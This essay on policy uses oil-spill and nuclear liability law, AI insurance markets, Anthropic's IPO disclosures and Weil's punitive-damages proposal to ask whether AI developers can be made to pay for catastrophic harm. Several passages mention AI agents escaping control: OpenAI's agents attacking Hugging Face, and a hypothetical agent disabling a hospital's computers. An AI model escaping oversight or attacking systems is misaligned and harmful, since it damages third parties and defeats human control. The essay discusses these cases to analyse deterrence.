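INPO's inspectors have even closer ties to the companies they inspect. The industry pays for all of INPO's work, and about a third of its technical staff are on loan or in liaison posts. These ties need not ruin an inspection, and people who have run a reactor are probably better at spotting a badly run one. The industry could also suffer badly if INPO's inspectors miss something, and an operator that ignores them may have to answer to its insurer and the NRC. If Anthropic ignored METR, METR could publish its objections but could not make Anthropic stop.

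## Oil tanker liability and the attempt to insure AI

Anthropic can ignore METR's objections, but a court can seize the assets of a company that ignores an order to pay damages. Liability law lets companies choose their own precautions and makes them pay for the harm they cause, so it deters them only up to the amount they can pay. In 1990 the United States greatly increased the sum that oil tanker owners must prove they can pay, and some researchers want a similar rule for AI developers.

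### The Oil Pollution Act

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. Until then, federal law generally limited a tanker owner's liability for clean-up costs to $150 per gross ton, a measure of a ship's volume. For a large tanker of 100,000 gross tons, that came to $15m. The Act raised the limit to $1,200 a ton, or $120m for the same ship, and also made owners pay for damage to wildlife, property and local businesses. The limit does not apply to an owner who is grossly negligent or breaks a federal safety rule, and states can set higher limits or none.

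Exxon spent about $4bn on clean-up, settlements, fines and damages, more than 30 times the new limit. An owner who had broken no rules could therefore leave others to pay most of the cost of such a spill.

Since the 1970s, owners had been required to prove that they could pay up to the old liability limit, and the Act raised this requirement to the new limit. Many tankers belonged to companies that owned one ship and little else, so without this requirement the owner could have avoided paying for a spill. Mutual clubs of shipowners insured most of the world's tankers, but they refused to provide the new guarantees because victims could then have claimed from the clubs directly. Shipping companies warned that oil imports would stop when the higher requirement took effect for tankers at the end of 1994. New specialist insurers provided the guarantees instead, and imports continued.

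Finally, the Act phased in double hulls, which leave a gap between the sea and the oil tanks. New tankers had to have them, but owners could keep using existing single-hulled ships until dates between 1995 and 2015, depending on each ship's size and age.

### Fewer spills, for several reasons

By the Coast Guard's count, tankers spilled about 5 million gallons in US waters in 1990 and less than 250,000 in each year from 1991 to 1999. This comparison overstates the law's effect. Congress passed the law after two unusually bad years, and a few big spills account for most of the oil, so the figures would probably have fallen anyway.

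Spills were also becoming rarer worldwide. ITOPF, which advises tanker owners on pollution, counts spills of more than 700 tonnes. There were about 25 a year in the 1970s, 9 in the 1980s, 8 in the 1990s, 3 in the 2000s and 2 in the 2010s. Most of the fall came before the Act.

Double hulls can't explain the drop in the early 1990s, because few tankers had them yet, but they probably helped later. Yip, Talley and Jin studied accidents in US waters between 2001 and 2008 and estimated that a double hull reduced the average size of a tanker spill by 62%.

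That leaves liability as a plausible cause of the early drop. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, reviewed the law in 1998. Relying on expert judgement rather than a statistical estimate, it partly credited shipowners' greater awareness of what a spill could cost them, along with tougher inspections by ports and by the oil companies that hired the ships. The new liability rules arrived at about the same time as new rules on emergency planning and the news of Exxon's enormous bill, and many ships sailed to both American and foreign ports. Comparing American spills with the world's therefore cannot fully separate these effects.

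Oil wells provide better evidence. Texas introduced an insurance requirement that made it harder for oil and gas producers to escape their liabilities through bankruptcy. The economist Judson Boomhower found that small producers then did less environmental damage and produced less, and that larger companies with better records made up most of the lost production. So requiring companies to be able to pay for the damage they cause can work partly by driving out those that were profitable only because they could leave others to pay.

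### When insurers reduce risk

Insurance can also make companies less careful, because somebody else will pay for their accidents. Whether this effect, which economists call moral hazard, outweighs the benefits of insurance depends heavily on how well the insurer can see how careful the companies are.

Suppose a company worth $1bn has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $20bn loss. It can lose only $1bn, so its expected loss is $1m a year. A precaution that costs $5m a year and halves the risk would save it only $0.5m a year, so it doesn't take the precaution. Now suppose the law makes the company insure the full $20bn. A fair premium is $20m a year. If the insurer can check that the company has taken the precaution, it will cut the premium by $10m, so the company takes it. If the insurer can't check, the premium is $20m either way, and the company has even less reason to be careful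 than when it was uninsured.

Insurance is less useful for a company that could pay the $20bn itself, because even without insurance the company would save $10m a year by taking the precaution. Insurance would at best preserve that incentive, and would remove it if the insurer were poor.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, collects cases where insurance helped reduce harm and cases where it didn't. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that crash-tests cars and publishes safety ratings, which no individual driver could afford. But one study found more road deaths as more drivers bought insurance, and insurers who cover company directors against lawsuits often do little to prevent misconduct.

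Trout concludes from these cases and from economic theory that insurers are most useful against rare, very large accidents that harm outsiders. Customers can stop buying from a company that sells them a dangerous product, but outsiders can't put that pressure on it. An insurer that could lose billions on one accident also has to investigate in advance rather than wait to learn from its claims. Insurers that specialise in one industry tend to do this better, especially mutuals, which their customers own. Clear and strict liability helps too, because otherwise an insurer may find it cheaper to argue about blame than to prevent accidents.

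Trout works for a company that insures AI, so these conclusions suit his employer. But he also argues against requiring insurance for every kind of AI harm, although such a requirement would presumably bring insurers more business.

### The nuclear liability pool

American nuclear operators already insure one another against a disaster. Congress set up the system in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 because private insurers would not cover the full cost of a nuclear accident and companies were unwilling to build reactors without a limit on their liability.

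The owner of each American nuclear power site buys $500m of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute up to about $166m per reactor, in yearly instalments. With about 94 reactors, the total available is about $16bn. The owners owe nothing beyond that, although Congress has promised to consider what else to do for the victims.

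In 2016 Japan's government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at ¥21.5 trillion, then about $190bn. If an American accident cost as much, the pool would pay about 8% of the cost. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that the cap limits what operators pay but not how much harm an accident can do.

The pool also gives an owner little extra reason to run a plant safely, because the owner of the reactor that fails contributes the same amount per reactor as everybody else. The shared payments give every owner a reason to worry about the others' plants, but that was not enough to make them act. Congress added the payments in 1975, and the operators set up INPO only in 1979, after Three Mile Island. Trout thinks the timing of the payments matters, because companies give more attention to a premium due every year than to one owed only after a disaster.

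### Insurers back away from AI

AI companies have nothing like the nuclear pool. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most insurance for the risks of AI agents is "silent", meaning that it is part of ordinary policies written without AI in mind. Insurers have not charged for this cover and may not know how much of it they provide. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, believed their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

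Many insurers are now trying to avoid covering AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has introduced generative AI exclusions that they can add to general liability policies. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use the exclusions. Even without the new exclusions, Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, which are among the ways an AI system might cause a catastrophe.

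Insurers have good reason to be nervous because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so one fault could affect a large share of an insurer's customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses for $10m each, and each has a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. If the failures are independent, the insurer pays out about $100m in most years. If all the businesses rely on one model and fail together, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10bn in the other. The average cost is the same in both cases, but an insurer with $200m set aside would survive only the first. An insurer that assumed independent failures would repeat the mistake the rating agencies made with mortgage bonds.

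The large developers seem to have little insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300m of cover for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of the $1.5bn it agreed to pay to settle a copyright case, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

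### Anthropic's warning to investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the filing US law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It added that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, could cover (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company also said its own policies might not provide "sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

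Nolan thought these might be the wildest risk disclosures ever made by a company going public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic had instead played the danger down to sound like a normal company. Either way, its managers can hardly claim later that they never considered such a loss.

Investors still bought the shares, which Anthropic sold at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had proposed two weeks after the filing. On 19 November, their first day of trading, the shares closed at $97.17 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). That valued the company at $1.3 trillion, according to Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026).

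Investors had once discussed a valuation of $2 trillion. An analyst quoted in Inquisitr's *Anthropic targets up to $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026) attributed the lower figure to the company's huge spending commitments, and Sorace's *Anthropic targets valuation around $1T in blockbuster AI IPO, below initial expectation* (2026) also linked it to costs. The warning may have had some effect too, but nobody knows what the shares would have fetched without it. Investors had already heard most of the warning, since Amodei had publicly estimated the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%.

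Even investors who believe every word have little reason to pay less. If they think there is a 0.5% chance of a disaster that would make the shares worthless, that should reduce the company's value by 0.5%, or $6.5bn. Nobody could detect an effect that small. On the first morning of trading, the shares fell from $111.50 to about $97 in half an hour, cutting the company's value by roughly $190bn.

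The reduction would also be the same however large the disaster was. The risk of extinction may not affect the price at all. If everybody dies, every other investment loses its value too, so investors have no reason to sell Anthropic and buy something else.

Disclosure can't make a company pay for the harm it does to other people. Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing counts harms only as they might become costs to Anthropic, and proposes a separate public statement of the harms to everyone else. Such a statement could help regulators, but it would not by itself cost the company anything. It also may not deter investors, since people bought XIV, an exchange-traded note that bet against stock market volatility, despite the blunt warning in its prospectus.

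A warning might matter more in court. Anthropic told investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", presumably because they would help show that it foresaw the harm. It also warned that delaying a model for safety reasons could hurt its competitive position (EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026)). Shareholders bear all the losses from such a delay but only some of the losses from a catastrophe.

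### Whether AI developers could pay

Trout tested whether AI companies are judgment-proof by asking if they could pay $20bn in damages, roughly the most that private insurers could cover for one company. In mid-2025 he concluded that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Anthropic, then worth about $60bn, might have gone bankrupt or might have been able to raise the money. OpenAI, worth $300bn, was in a similar position.

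Those doubts are now out of date. In October 2026 Anthropic had $131bn on hand, according to Mowshowitz, more than six times the $20bn benchmark. Its share sale then raised $81.3bn (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)), though some of that may have gone to existing shareholders. Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI was last valued at $852bn, so it could very probably raise $20bn, about 2% of its value.

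The table shows what share of the losses from a societal catastrophe Anthropic could pay with the cash it held before the share sale, and what share it could pay if it could somehow turn its entire market value into cash.

| Size of the loss | Share payable from $131bn of cash | Share payable from $1.3 trillion of market value |
|---|---|---|
| $20bn | All | All |
| $500bn | 26% | All |
| $5 trillion | 2.6% | 26% |

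The cash column is more realistic for a disaster, because a company's market value depends on the profits investors expect, and those expectations would collapse if its model had just caused a catastrophe. Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $800bn on computing, so its suppliers might compete with the victims for whatever money was left.

Frontier developers could pay damages for a $20bn loss, and ordinary liability should already give the richest of them a reason to prevent one. Requiring them to insure against it would not give them much more to lose. Neither the developers nor the insurance industry could cover a loss in the trillions. All American property and liability insurers together hold a surplus of about $1.1 trillion.

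Trout expected ability to pay to be the main problem and was surprised to conclude that it wasn't. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20bn in cash for accidents. He thinks they are more likely to neglect catastrophic risk because they are racing one another and because founders tend to be overconfident. The company that builds the most powerful systems fastest may also be the one that most underestimates the danger, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

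He therefore wants the law to make the main developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through one mutual that they own. The mutual would study a risk that its members are too busy or too optimistic to study, and fund safety research that no single company would fund. This could help where companies neglect the risk, but less where they knowingly accept it. It would also spread losses poorly, because there are so few developers. If five companies shared a $20bn loss equally, each would pay $4bn, whereas the nuclear pool can divide its costs among 94 reactors. However, sharing such large losses would give each company a strong reason to find out what its rivals are doing.

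### Charging for the catastrophe in advance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has proposed making developers pay in advance for the risk of a catastrophe whose damages would be too large to pay afterwards. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that reveals a risk of a much larger one, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Courts normally award punitive damages to punish outrageous conduct, but Weil would use them to charge a developer for a danger it had imposed on everyone, even if it had not acted maliciously.

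Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of harm. Society's expected loss from it is $1bn. The catastrophe would bankrupt the developer and might stop the courts from working, so assume nobody would collect damages. The same release has a 1 in 50 chance of a smaller incident, such as an agent escaping and disabling a hospital's computers, which would do $50m of harm. Under ordinary liability, the developer expects to pay only 1/50 of $50m, or $1m.

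To make the developer's expected payment match the catastrophic risk, the punitive damages D have to satisfy

1/50 × D = 1/10,000 × $10 trillion = $1bn,

so D is $50bn. Anthropic could pay that from its cash. Now suppose a safeguard costs $300m and halves both risks. Under ordinary liability it saves the developer $0.5m, but under Weil's rule it saves about $500m, so the developer would buy it.

The rule would suit an incident like OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, where ordinary damages might cover little more than repairs and lost business. A court would also have to consider how likely a similar escape was to end in catastrophe, which would have given OpenAI a reason to consider that risk before the agents escaped.

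But the answer depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows. If a jury put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, the damages in the example would be $500bn, enough to ruin the company. At 1 in 100,000, they would be $5bn. The safeguard would then save the developer only about $50m, so the developer would not buy it. NASA's managers and engineers disagreed by a factor of a thousand about the risk of a spacecraft that had already flown 24 times, and experts in such a trial could easily disagree as much. Weil's defenders can reply that ordinary liability also implies an estimate, since charging nothing for the risk treats it as zero. Insurers and courts could also use tests of how models behave, which Trout and colleagues suggest as a partial substitute for records of past losses.

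American courts would probably not allow punitive damages of 1,000 times the harm, as in the example, without new legislation. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the harm will rarely be constitutional. At nine times the harm, the damages in the example would be $450m, and the safeguard would save the developer about $5m. The limit is stricter for accidents at sea. A jury awarded $5bn in punitive damages over the Exxon Valdez spill, but in 2008 the Supreme Court limited them to $507.5m, equal to the compensation. A law written specifically for AI might survive a challenge.

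A developer might also respond by preventing or hiding the smaller incidents while leaving the larger danger in place. For example, it could train a model not to attack hospitals without making it any less likely to escape. The prospect of a $50bn bill would also give staff a very strong reason not to report what they saw, whereas aviation's confidential reporting system encourages people to report.

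### Proving harm and collecting the money

Victims of an oil spill can usually tell which ship the oil came from, but causation is often harder to prove with AI. If a terrorist makes a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, the victims may have to show that the terrorist would have failed without it, even though similar information was available in books. Even in the pending suits over ChatGPT, where the families have transcripts, no court has yet decided whether the chatbot caused a death. Weil's rule at least applies to smaller incidents, where the evidence is more likely to survive. Proof was easier in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had logs of what its agents did.

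Another problem is that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can't withdraw them or watch how people use them. Many of these developers have far less money than Anthropic, and some are Chinese companies from which American plaintiffs might never collect damages. Heavy damages against American companies could push customers towards open-weight models by raising the price of more accountable developers' products.

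The Oil Pollution Act largely avoided this problem because oil has to arrive at a port. The Coast Guard could turn away a tanker from any country if its owner could not prove they were able to pay. A government could require the same proof from anyone who sells access to a frontier model or hosts one for American businesses. This rule would cover many commercial users of foreign models, but not a criminal who had already downloaded the weights.

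Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent for anyone who expects insurers to make AI companies safer. Schwarcz and Wolff, whose work Trout cites, found that after a break-in, insurers bring in lawyers who help keep damaging findings secret. This protects the client in court but makes it harder for anyone to learn from the attack. Other researchers found that new tools for analysing security data had changed insurers' behaviour very little.

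Trout thinks strict liability would help, because a company that must pay whether or not it was careless gains less by hiding evidence of carelessness. But under Weil's rule, the company would still gain a lot by hiding evidence of a larger danger. A legislature that adopted the rule would also need to require developers to report incidents to a regulator, even if their insurers' lawyers advised against it.
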